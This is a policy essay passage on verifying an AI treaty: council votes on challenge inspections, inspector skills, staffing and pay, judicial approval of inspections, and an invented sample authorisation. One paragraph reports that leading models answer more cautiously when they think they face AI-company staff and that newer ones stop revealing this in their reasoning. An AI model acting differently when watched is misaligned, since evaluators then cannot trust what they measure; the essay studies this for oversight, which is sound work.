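A challenge inspection is better at uncovering a hidden cluster than at stopping a training run, because the inspectors may arrive after the run has finished. If the electrician reported the site after a week and the Council took five days to decide, the developer could already have a prohibited model. With 10,000 chips, the run would take about 28 hours, only slightly longer than the deadline for access.

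### Whether the Council is independent enough

*Article III* on the If Anyone Builds It website describes a version of the Council in which each of the 15 members has one vote and none has a veto. A permanent member of the Security Council could therefore face an inspection it voted against.

Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, the text does not exclude the suspected country or its accuser from voting. It is also unclear how many votes are needed. If Anyone Builds It's *Article X* requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which suggests eight of the 15 members. But only ten members are needed for a meeting, and if the majority were counted from those present, six votes could be enough, which a country inspected on that basis would dispute.

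A more basic weakness is that the members are governments. They need not give reasons, and the only test they must apply is whether the information is credible. An ally of the suspected country could vote no for the sake of a trade deal. Requiring a majority of 15 makes it harder for any one government to arrange or block an inspection, but nobody neutral examines the evidence.

The paper's Council is much less independent. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus, so either country could block any inspection on its own soil. The paper describes its challenge inspections as modelled on those in the chemical weapons treaty, but it reverses that treaty's most important rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's Executive Council vote to stop it.

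If there were only two members, the suspected country could veto an inspection unless it lost its vote, in which case the accuser would decide alone. A third party would therefore have to decide, such as the head of the technical body or a standing panel that both countries had appointed in advance.

MIRI's researchers argue that the small Council reflects who leads in AI and can change the rules quickly. They also expect each of the two countries to use its own intelligence agencies to check the other. These are reasonable arguments for letting two countries run the treaty day to day, but weaker ones for giving each a veto over inspections of its own undeclared sites, where the other has no resident inspectors and most needs to look.

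### What makes information credible

Neither version defines "credible information". The electrician's report would be stronger if it stated what she saw, when, and how she came to see it, and stronger still if an independent source supported it.

Suppose one in 100 of the buildings the analysts consider contains a hidden cluster. If a tip like hers is ten times as likely to concern a building with a hidden cluster as one without, it raises the probability from 1% to about 9%. If the missing chips are equally strong evidence from a separate source, the two together raise it to about 50%. Two tips from people who had heard the same rumour would raise it much less.

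A 9% chance of finding a secret cluster would be a good reason to inspect a warehouse, but far too weak a reason to bomb it. If there is no cluster, counting the chips takes up only a day or two of the owner's time. Yet the paper words the two standards almost identically, requiring "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for the use of force. A negotiated treaty should explicitly set a much higher standard for the use of force.

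### What protects a private owner

The treaty imposes its duties on governments. Article X gives the warehouse's owner no notice, no hearing and no way to challenge the inspection. A cloud company at a declared facility would be in much the same position under Article VII.

The paper says companies would keep their chips, even if they had to move them to a monitored building and use them remotely. It adds that the American government could compensate owners if it took property for the treaty's purposes. It cites as a precedent the statute that applied the chemical weapons treaty to American companies, but does not discuss that statute's warrant procedure. An American law for this treaty would need a warrant procedure that could be completed within 24 hours.

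Companies also have reason to worry that inspections could expose their secrets. Inspectors must not disclose secrets that are irrelevant to compliance, but the paper's technical body must pass all the information it has that bears on compliance to the United States and China, unfiltered. A French developer would thus depend on individual inspectors to keep its methods from the two countries where its strongest foreign competitors are based. Another article denies countries access to models they did not train. This should cover the weights, but it is less clear whether it covers code and training data.

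The researchers point out that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaking secrets. Article X has no equivalent, but adding one would be easy. The paper would let more sensitive declared sites rely more on automated checks and give foreigners less physical access. The researchers concede that other countries may consider this unfair.

### What happens if a country refuses

Article X does not say what happens if the host country refuses to admit inspectors. The matter would go to the Council, which could find a violation and then require more monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI*, the Council's recommendations could then go to the UN Security Council, where every permanent member has a veto, even one that had just lost the vote over its own inspection.

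Under the paper's consensus rule, the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves. Article XII would then let the other act alone if it had credible evidence of prohibited work. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, it could take Protective Actions, which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and launching military strikes. It would have to explain these actions publicly and stop once the threat had ended. The Council would review them afterwards, again by consensus.

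MIRI argues that states have always acted against serious threats and that written limits make such action less open to abuse. It also thinks an explicit threat would deter cheating. But the arrangement is dangerous, because a country that blocked an inspection might hold out against sanctions, and its rival would then have to decide, without the evidence inspectors could have provided, whether to attack. The rival could also skip sanctions in an emergency, and might well treat a suspected 12-day training run as one. The treaty does call on members not to regard a justified strike as a provocation, but a nuclear power whose data centre has been struck may not feel bound by that.

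Treating refusal of an inspection as a violation in itself, with a penalty agreed beforehand, would be safer. The draft already controls chip sales, so the Council could suspend deliveries to the country until inspectors had been inside. This would put a country that imports its chips at a serious disadvantage within a year or two, as its older chips became outdated.

### Starting with a smaller inspectorate

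Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards for frontier AI, check compliance, and help members share the benefits. The proposal's central penalty is in a companion agreement, which would bar countries that did not comply from importing the most advanced chips. Unlike MIRI, which wants to stop frontier training, Belfield wants to make it safer.

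On-site inspections would be the last of Belfield's five phases, after joint testing of models, shared standards and remote monitoring. They would begin as trials of the random rack checks described at the start. Belfield notes that the IAEA took 13 years to agree its model for inspections. The trials would teach inspectors a good deal while revealing few secrets. They would not find the warehouse, however, because inspectors would check racks only at the largest known clusters.

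Chennery and colleagues, a research team at the Alva Myrdal Centre, would also postpone an international inspectorate. They recommend starting with bilateral oversight between a government and an AI laboratory while countries prepare the larger body. In their data on past treaties, inspectors from institutions tended to get access to wider areas, while countries inspecting each other concentrated on particular items in more depth. This suggests a reason to want the international body eventually, since finding an undeclared cluster requires access to wider areas.

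The automatic trigger that Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed at the same centre could solve the problem of the veto. The United States and China would agree once on what counts as an anomaly, and neither could then block the inspections that followed. But the trigger would have to be very accurate. Kimpson and colleagues' simulated power detector raised false alarms on 0.1% of days. In a country with 60 monitored data centres, that comes to

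60 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 22

false alarms a year, which is more than the limit of 20 inspections. Resident inspectors could investigate alarms at declared sites, leaving challenge inspections for the places where nobody is watching. An automatic trigger would do less for those places, since a small hidden cluster may have no meter that inspectors can read.

### Whether major powers would admit inspectors

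The most common objection is that neither the United States nor China would let the other's inspectors into its most valuable data centres. This objection has some historical support. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the biological weapons treaty because they feared for their trade secrets. Belfield expects the agency he proposes to consist of American allies, without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over chip export controls and Western fears of espionage.

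The Soviet Union did eventually accept American inspectors at its missile sites. China already admits the IAEA, which works there alongside two Chinese nuclear agencies, and *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests this arrangement could be a useful precedent for AI. But as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, whereas a challenge inspection would target a site it had not offered.

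MIRI's researchers agree that the political will for such a treaty does not exist today. They think it could appear suddenly after a crisis or a near miss, and that governments should have a text ready. They also count on access to chips as an incentive to join. Under Article I of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty, only members could own chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. That should persuade most countries that depend on imported chips. It would have less effect on the United States and China, whose agreement the treaty needs before it can deny chips to anyone.

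The researchers therefore describe a gradual route. The two countries would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test verification methods together only after taking these steps.

Part of the second stage may have begun. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for AI incidents. It is unclear whether the talks have covered verification. An incident channel lets each government hear what the other decides to report, but not check it. The two governments could still test inspection methods long before agreeing on any limits, for instance by letting each other's experts count the chips in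 one civilian data centre that the host picks.

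## The skills inspectors need and where they could come from

Inspecting a training run takes people who can examine chips, trace cables, read training logs, protect secrets and stay within the law. No one person has all these skills, so inspectors have to work in teams. The hardest people to find are engineers who have trained large models, because AI companies pay them several times what an inspectorate usually offers.

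### What inspectors have to know

A technician with a scanner can count chips, but telling whether someone has altered one takes an engineer who knows its circuits and firmware. The same engineer has to judge a chip's records of the operations it has performed. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that track how many operations it performs. Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering, so an inspector would have to confirm that a reading was genuine before relying on it.

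Training logs are confusing to anyone who has not run a large job. Long runs often crash and restart from a checkpoint, and engineers change settings partway through. An inexperienced inspector might mistake a restart for an undeclared second run, or believe an operator who falsely describes a second run as a restart.

Inspectors also need to interview well. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. An inspector who has built similar systems is more likely to notice when an engineer's answer is evasive.

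If the question is what a model can do, the team needs an evaluator. In August 2026 Transluce reported that leading models behave slightly differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. Their answers tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Krywko reports that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. An evaluator should therefore repeat tests under several identities. Brundage and colleagues add that providers sometimes substitute a weaker version of a model when their servers are overloaded, without telling the testers, so an evaluator should also confirm which version is answering before drawing conclusions.

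The remaining skills are less specific to AI. The team needs people who can record a hash of each file when it is copied, list everyone who handles it afterwards, and secure the inspectors' own laptops so that thieves can't get in through them. It also needs a lawyer, because a court may reject even good evidence if the inspectors had no authority to look for it, as happened to the European Commission in *Deutsche Bahn*.

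### A team for one inspection

Eight people could check the 10,000-chip hall discussed earlier for an undeclared training run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Member | Work | Likely error without this person |
|---|---|---|
| Lead inspector with legal training | Keeps the team within the authorisation, deals with the operator, signs the report | Inspectors open files they had no right to see, and a court rejects the finding |
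| Two data-centre technicians | Read every serial number and open servers | Engineers spend days counting, or somebody damages a server |
| Chip engineer | Examines sampled chips for altered hardware or firmware | Altered chips pass as sound |
| Power and network engineer | Reads meters, traces cables and estimates how much computing the hall did | An inefficient job looks like a hidden one, or the team misses a link to another hall |
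| Training engineer | Compares logs with the declared jobs and questions staff | The team believes a false description of a job |
| Forensic examiner | Copies and hashes permitted records and looks for deletions | The operator can claim that the inspectors changed the logs |
| Security officer | Controls the team's devices and notes, and checks what leaves the site | The inspection leaks the operator's secrets |

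The security officer and the forensic examiner should be different people, because the security officer has to be able to stop the examiner from copying too much.

The scope of the inspection determines how long it takes. If the chip engineer needs 20 minutes for each chip, a sample of 300 takes 100 hours, or more than 12 working days. By the earlier calculation, a sample of 40 would be enough for a run of this size, and checking it would take less than two days.

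This team has no model evaluator because the question is only about compute. To find out whether the developer had tested a half-trained model for biological-weapons skills, inspectors would bring an evaluator and a biologist instead of the technicians. Chiodo thinks an audit team should include every role on the development team, since auditors cannot check work that none of them understands. That is good advice for auditing a whole company, but a narrow inspection needs fewer people.

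### How many people do this work in 2026

The EU's AI Office has about 145 staff, according to a Commission official cited in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The researcher Théophile Touzet estimates that about 35 of them supervise the most capable models, while Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* gives 37. At the end of July, Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. This figure is so close to the others that it may refer to the same team rather than extra staff.

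This unit had trouble hiring and lacked a permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. According to tportal, its current head has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy but has not worked directly on AI safety, so the technical knowledge has to come from the staff. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the team to 160 people by 2030, and predicts that officials will act mainly on complaints until then. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) noted that in October the Commission was still facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

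The UK's AI Security Institute is larger. It reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues, but it has no power to compel companies.

Its American counterpart recently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In July Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gave the British institute more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding. The funding gap was smaller there because the American total included half of a two-year, $10 million loan. A bill in Congress would give the American centre $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the work will need closer to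 $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The American centre has also had trouble keeping its leaders and its independence. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. The next director resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An inspectorate in that position would struggle to convince a foreign government, or a company out of favour with the President, that it chose its targets neutrally.

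Private evaluators are smaller still. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated from public information that METR had 21–50 staff, Apollo Research had 15–20, and the field of frontier AI safety assessment probably had only a few hundred full-time workers in total. The six people Apollo is sending to OpenAI would be 30–40% of its January staff. Apollo has probably hired since then, but a few projects like this could still occupy most of its staff.

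A few dozen inspectors could be enough to cover the largest data centres. If a team of eight needed three weeks for each inspection, including preparation and the report, it could complete about 15 a year. Four teams, or 32 people, could then visit 60 sites once a year. The EU's unit for advanced models is roughly that size, but its staff already have other work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. They recommend a separate inspectorate for AI instead of adding to the IAEA's duties.

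### How much assurance a team can give

A larger team with more access can justify a stronger conclusion. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels according to how confident the auditors can be. Their cost estimates below are very uncertain, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that large investments would begin soon after January 2026.

| Level | Length | What auditors examine | What they could still miss | Cost | Ready |
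|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, through an API, and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months | Several systems, samples of logs, compute records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Any model, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
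| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tests of the hardware and short-notice visits | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's work inside Anthropic seems closer to level 2 than level 3, because Anthropic keeps some information off limits.

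Level 4 is meant to give enough confidence for a treaty between rivals. Several independently chosen teams would check the same company without relying on one another. They would destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and other specialists would try to defeat the monitoring. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for revealing undeclared compute.

Brundage and colleagues judge this infeasible today, largely because auditors cannot tell whether they have seen everything. An employee can carry a model's weights out on a USB stick, and it is extremely hard to prove that nobody has. Much of the information that would reassure auditors is also what the company most needs to protect. Because a company can change its systems soon after a visit, auditors would need instruments that monitor a site continuously without exposing its secrets. Most of these instruments still need research.

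If the law lets them in, inspectors can already arrive at a data centre unannounced and count its chips, but they can't certify that a determined cheat has hidden nothing anywhere. A government that only needs to answer a narrow question can therefore order such a visit without waiting for level 4.

### The pay gap

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000–3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Arms control bodies have usually recruited from fields where private companies offer fewer alternative jobs.

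But most of the team above would not come from AI laboratories. Governments already hire lawyers, forensic examiners and security officers, and data-centre contractors employ plenty of technicians. If each of the four teams had two engineers earning $600,000 and six other members earning $130,000, annual salaries would total about $2 million a team, or $7.9 million in all. That is less than CAISSI's annual budget, although it excludes travel, equipment and offices.

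Pay rules may therefore be a bigger problem than the total cost. Dagens PS attributes the EU's slow recruitment largely to its rigid salary scales. Brundage and colleagues suggest a way around this, modelled on the board that oversees American audit firms. That board is a non-profit that can pay more than the government does, but the government approves its standards. An AI inspectorate could employ its engineers through a similar body and leave decisions about access to officials or judges.

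The British institute's technical staff show that some good people will accept less money, but keeping them is harder. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the rule drives away expertise. In an AI inspectorate, such a limit would do less harm among training engineers, whose knowledge of current methods soon goes out of date, than among lead inspectors, who improve with each visit.

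### Staff who come from the laboratories or go to them

A former laboratory employee knows where a developer might hide a training run, but may also own shares in the company, which can be hard to sell quickly if it is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning any part of the company they audit, and require the rest of the team to disclose what they own. They would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

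This compromise works for somebody who checks serial numbers, but it is less convincing for the training engineer, whose task may be narrow but could decide the outcome of the whole inspection. An inspectorate could instead bar engineers from inspecting their former employers for a year or two after they leave. Somebody who had just left Google could still inspect Anthropic immediately, so the rule would limit the inspectorate very little.

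The risks are greater when inspectors leave. An inspector who hopes to join a company next year has a reason to be lenient with it, and one who joins its rival could take secrets with them. A cooling-off period would have to cover both the inspected company and its rivals, which could exclude nearly every employer that wanted the inspector's skills. The inspectorate would probably have to pay departing inspectors during this period. If two of its eight highly paid engineers left each year, paying each a year's salary would cost $1.2 million in total, which seems reasonable for protecting information this valuable.

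Inspectors can also become too close to a company without changing jobs. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving auditors desks among the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the inspectors would help, but each new group would have to learn the company's systems. A firm that supplies inspectors should not also sell advice to the companies they inspect. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, as Brundage and colleagues recall, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron.

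### Where to find more inspectors

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wants CAISSI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. Such secondments would give an inspectorate recent knowledge without asking anyone to leave the private sector permanently. Chip makers, cloud companies, universities and national supercomputing centres could lend staff. AI laboratories have the most relevant people, but those people would soon return to a company with an interest in the inspection results.

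A standing roster would let an inspectorate call on specialists only when it needs them. The inspectorate could vet them and settle conflicts of interest in advance, but some would be busy when a short-notice inspection came up. If each training engineer on the roster had a 30% chance of being free within a day, at least two would be available 85% of the time from a roster of ten, and 99% of the time from a roster of 20. This assumes that their commitments are unrelated, so the roster should not consist mostly of people who are busy at the same time, such as academics during exam periods.

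Training programmes can also increase the supply of inspectors. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered qualifications and extra training for academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills. Courses and practice inspections could teach an engineer to handle evidence or a lawyer to understand a job record. They cannot easily provide experience of the largest training runs, because universities do not have clusters of that size, so an inspectorate would have to hire a few people from industry.

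AI can do much of the reading, but METR's inquiry used OpenAI's own model for this. An inspectorate could avoid this dependence by running a model with publicly available weights on its own computers. That model might be less capable, but the inspected company could not change it or withdraw access.

Inspectors would also have to check how many relevant records the model missed. Suppose it marks 200 of 10,000 records as relevant, and inspectors read 300 of the others at random and find none that are relevant. By the sampling formula given earlier, they can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the unmarked records, or fewer than 98, are relevant. A missed record could be the only log of a hidden run, so the training engineer should personally read the records of all the largest jobs, whether or not the model marked them.

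## How a judge could approve an inspection, with a sample authorisation

A judge who approves an inspection of a training run has to decide whether the evidence supports the suspicion, whether a less revealing check would be enough to test it, and whether the scope is wider than necessary. She can do this without knowing how to train a model, but she needs an accurate account of what the inspectors would see. If that account is wrong, she may approve an inspection quite different from the one she intends.

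The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves surveillance for foreign intelligence and usually hears only from the government. In 2011 the government told the court that some of the National Security Agency's taps on internet cables could not pick out single emails. The taps collected bundles of messages, of which perhaps one concerned a target, and so took in tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year. The court had approved the collection without knowing this. Judge John Bates wrote that it was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme.

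In 2015 Congress required the court's presiding judges to keep a list of at least five outside advisers who are eligible to see classified material and have expertise in, for example, privacy or communications technology. The court must normally appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, and may appoint a technical expert in any case. But a judge who has misunderstood the technology may not realise she needs an expert. For AI inspections, it would be safer to have an adviser read every application. One or two advisers could manage this if an inspectorate made 60 visits a year.

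### Britain's two-stage approval

Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* regulates how the police and intelligence agencies intercept communications and hack devices. It does not provide for inspections of AI companies, but a law on inspections could copy its approval procedure, known as the double lock. A minister decides to issue a warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve the decision before the warrant takes effect. For most police hacking, a chief officer takes the minister's place.

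The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on whether the warrant is necessary for a purpose the Act allows, such as national security, and whether what it permits is proportionate to its aim. She applies the principles of judicial review, so she examines whether the minister's decision was lawful and justified instead of making the decision herself. She must also review the conclusions carefully enough to satisfy the Act's privacy duties, which include considering whether less intrusive means could achieve the same aim.

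The question about less intrusive means is the most useful part of the test for AI. Neither the EU's rules on access to models nor the American chemical weapons statute requires anyone independent to ask it beforehand. A commissioner who received a request for model weights could ask why the inspectors had not first tried the job records, and refuse the request if they had no good reason.

A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister may then ask the head of the commissioners, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to decide. Brian Leveson, a retired judge, holds that post. His office, IPCO, has a Technology Advisory Panel that advises on changes in technology and on less intrusive ways to use the powers. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists six panel members that year, including the chair, a computer scientist. Commissioners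 can discuss an application with the panel before deciding, but it does not examine every warrant. Panel members also joined inspections of MI5, GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency) and several police forces, so they have seen some of the systems they advise on.

Even a well-advised judge depends on what officials show her. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to let Leveson see certain documents, the first such refusal by a public authority, and Leveson did not get them until September 2024. A law on AI inspections should require the inspectorate to disclose everything relevant to an application, including facts that weaken it, and let the judge cancel an authorisation if the inspectorate fails to do so.

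The double lock also excludes the person under surveillance, who would know to stop talking if told. Companies that receive orders under the Act can challenge them, but slowly. The press reported in early 2025 that the Home Secretary had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud data. According to Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the order existed only on 19 November 2026, against the government's wishes. The tribunal will hear crucial parts of the case in private. An AI company will know about an inspection as soon as the inspectors arrive, so there is much less reason to exclude the company from the proceedings after that.

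### Whether rare refusals are a bad sign

In 2024 the commissioners refused 13 applications, according to IPCO: one of 3,059 targeted interception warrants, eight of 3,036 targeted warrants for hacking devices, one warrant for a class of bulk datasets, and three requests to keep legally privileged material. They considered about 7,200 applications that they had the power to refuse, so they refused fewer than one in 500.

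Critics take such figures as a sign that the judges defer to the government. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference*, said the commissioner is "no rubber stamp", but he is a minister in the government that asks for the warrants. A better defence is that officials improve their applications because they know a judge will read them. In 2024 commissioners sought outside clarification in 93 cases. In most of these, the applicant supplied enough information or revised the application, and the commissioner approved it.

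This defence is only partly convincing. Even if none of the 93 cases overlapped with the 13 refusals, commissioners visibly intervened in only about 1.5% of applications. The figures also leave out earlier scrutiny, such as a minister rejecting a weak request before it reaches a commissioner. Before the double lock existed, the Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016) reported that senior officials or ministers had asked for more information on 64 occasions in a year and that ministers had refused six interception warrants.

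Reviewers sometimes send back a larger share. IPCO's own staff, rather than judges, decide most requests for communications data, such as who called whom and when. EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) reports IPCO's counts for 2025 as 349,097 applications submitted and 316,961 authorised, a gap of about 9%. Staff probably returned some of the other applications for correction, so the gap is not a refusal rate.

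Canada publishes more about its reviewer's objections. Its Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, reviews ministers' authorisations for two intelligence agencies. In 2025 he approved 13 of 14 authorisations and part of the other. He also made 33 remarks about legal or factual problems, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Intelligence Commissioner's 2025 Annual Report tabled in Parliament* (2026). These remarks did not affect the result, so the approval rate does not reflect them.

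A refusal rate near zero could mean that applicants are careful or that judges are lenient, so an AI inspection court should publish more informative figures, such as how often judges shortened the period, removed a type of record or reduced a sample. A second judge could also review a random tenth of the applications without knowing the first judge's decision. If the second judge regularly wanted narrower limits, that would suggest the court was approving applications too easily.

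### How courts limit searches of digital records

A warrant under the US Fourth Amendment must particularly describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. Officers searching paper files can leave irrelevant folders behind, but federal rules let them copy a whole computer drive and search the copy later. In a computer search, the description therefore limits what officers may look for more than what they take.

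*United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing* shows how a search can expose far more data than investigators had grounds to seek. In 2004, federal agents investigating steroid dealing had grounds to suspect ten baseball players. They got a warrant to search the company that ran the sport's drug tests, which the players had taken on a promise of anonymity. The warrant required computer specialists to separate the relevant data from the rest, but the lead investigator himself looked through a copied directory containing results for hundreds of players. The government then used what it found to seek more warrants.

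In 2009 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld orders to return the records and set rules for future digital searches. The government would have to give up the right to use evidence of other crimes found while sorting the data. Specialists or an outside party would do the sorting, and would not tell investigators about anything outside the warrant. The application would have to state honestly how likely anyone was to destroy the data. The search method would have to target only the data the warrant covered, and the government would have to return or destroy the rest.

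These rules are no longer binding. In September 2010 the same court replaced its opinion with one that again upheld the return of the records and warned that sorting must not become a way to get data the government has no grounds to collect. The rules now appeared only in a concurring opinion by five of the judges, and the court confirmed in 2013 that they were guidance. A judge may still impose similar conditions, but a warrant without them can be valid. A legislature could write them into a statute on AI inspections, where the amount of irrelevant and valuable data is likely to be far greater than in the baseball case.

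Who should do the sorting is much disputed. Prosecutors often use a filter team of government staff who are not working on the case and who remove privileged documents before the investigators see the rest. In 2019 another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, stopped a filter team that was reading a Baltimore law firm's emails. More than 99% of the about 52,000 emails had no apparent connection with the client under investigation, and the court held that the judge should not have given the task to the prosecutors' colleagues.

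The alternative is a special master, an outsider who is appointed by the court and reports to it. After the FBI searched the office of Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's lawyer, in April 2018, a retired judge reviewed the seized material for privilege. The review took about four months, which would be too slow for most AI inspections. She also knew how to recognise a privileged letter, whereas few judges or prosecutors could tell whether a configuration file reveals a valuable training method. A filter team for AI would therefore need an engineer who understands model training, answers to the court and has no other part in the inspection.

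### A sample authorisation

The law, company and facts in the sample authorisation below are invented, and the numbers build on the earlier example of a hall with 10,000 chips.

Suppose a law requires operators to declare every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, to accept a power meter on the building and to keep job records for a year. Northmoor Compute has declared that it used Hall 4 only to answer users' questions between March and May. The inspectorate suspects a training run. Its director issues the authorisation, and a judge has to approve it before inspectors enter.

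| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 14 of the Compute Inspection Act. The director issued this authorisation on 7 June and the judge approved it on 8 June, after reading the court's technical adviser's written opinion. |
| Evidence | The power meter gave an alarm for training on every day from 8 April to 8 May. From March to May the chips were busy for about 22 million chip-hours, but Northmoor's declared work explains only 14 million. A supplier's invoice from March lists fast cables linking all the hall's servers, which the declared work did not need. |
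| Question | Between 1 April and 15 May, did Hall 4 carry out a training run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP that Northmoor had not declared? |
| Site | Hall 4 and the room that holds its job records. The other halls and the offices are outside the scope. |
| Records | For each job on more than 500 chips between 1 April and 15 May: start, end, number and type of chips, average utilisation, and a code in place of the customer's name. Inspectors may ask staff to explain these entries. |
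| Sample | All serial numbers. Closer examination of 40 chips, which the inspectors draw at random. |
| Permitted outputs | The chip total and any mismatches with the declared list; the number of altered chips; unexplained chip-hours; the estimated size of the largest training run, with a margin of error; and an answer of yes, no or inconclusive. |
| Excluded material | Weights, checkpoints, source code, training data, users' prompts and answers, and legal advice. |
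| Inspectors | The eight people on the attached list. None has worked for Northmoor or a customer of Hall 4 in the past two years. |
| Duration | From 09:00 on 9 June to 18:00 on 13 June. |
| Minimisation | Inspectors copy records only to numbered, encrypted drives, and give Northmoor a list of the files with their hashes. The inspectorate deletes irrelevant copies within 14 days and the rest 30 days after the case ends, and certifies this to the judge. |
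| Objection | Northmoor and affected customers have until 09:00 on 10 June to object before inspectors open any records. Until then, inspectors may only count and examine chips. They seal any item in dispute and continue with the rest. The judge rules within 48 hours, and no penalty builds up in the meantime. |
| Extension | If more than 1 million chip-hours remain unexplained, inspectors may read the same entries for smaller jobs after giving 12 hours' notice. More days, other records or another period need a new application, with reasons. |

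In an American court this would be an administrative warrant, because the evidence concerns a false declaration and need not prove a crime. The adviser should tell the judge that two of the three pieces of evidence come from the same meter. At 40% utilisation, 8 million chip-hours would be enough for about 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but badly written software could also waste that many chip-hours. Thirty-one alarms in a row must have a common cause, but it could be a scientific simulation with the same rhythm as training. The invoice matters because it is independent of the meter.

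The records cover 45 days instead of the whole quarter because the alarms occurred over 31 days, and a week on either side allows time to set up the job and save the results. A longer period would invite the objection that succeeded in *Michelin*. The sample of 40 chips comes from the earlier calculation for a run of this size.

Whether Northmoor broke the rule could depend on the entry for utilisation. Suppose the records show one job on 9,600 chips for 31 days. At full speed those chips could have done about 2.57 × 10²⁵ operations, so the job crossed the limit only if its average utilisation was above 39%. Without the utilisation entry, inspectors could establish that Northmoor had hidden a big job but not that it had broken the rule. Since the figure comes from Northmoor's own software, the power engineer would have to compare it with the meter readings.

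The rule about numbered drives comes from a British failure. GCHQ estimates that it cannot immediately locate thousands of its removable storage devices, such as USB sticks, according to Cybernews' *The UK’s spy agency struggles to locate thousands of USB sticks*. Some may hold data that the agency collected under the Investigatory Powers Act. An inspectorate cannot certify that it has deleted a copy if it has lost track of the drive.

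Drafts usually go wrong in the clause on records, because the inspectorate doesn't want to miss anything. Here is a bad version next to the corrected one:

| Too broad | Corrected |
|---|---|
| "Inspectors may examine and copy all records, data and systems relating to the training or safety of AI models at the site." | "Inspectors may read and copy the start, end, number and type of chips, average utilisation and customer code of each job on more than 500 chips in Hall 4 between 1 April and 15 May." |

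The broad clause has no dates and would let inspectors copy the weights of every model in the building, including models belonging to customers nobody suspects. It also gives Northmoor nothing specific to object to. Under the corrected clause, a clerk could tell whether an inspector had exceeded its limits. The extension covers smaller jobs in case somebody split the run among them.

### When inspectors find a different breach

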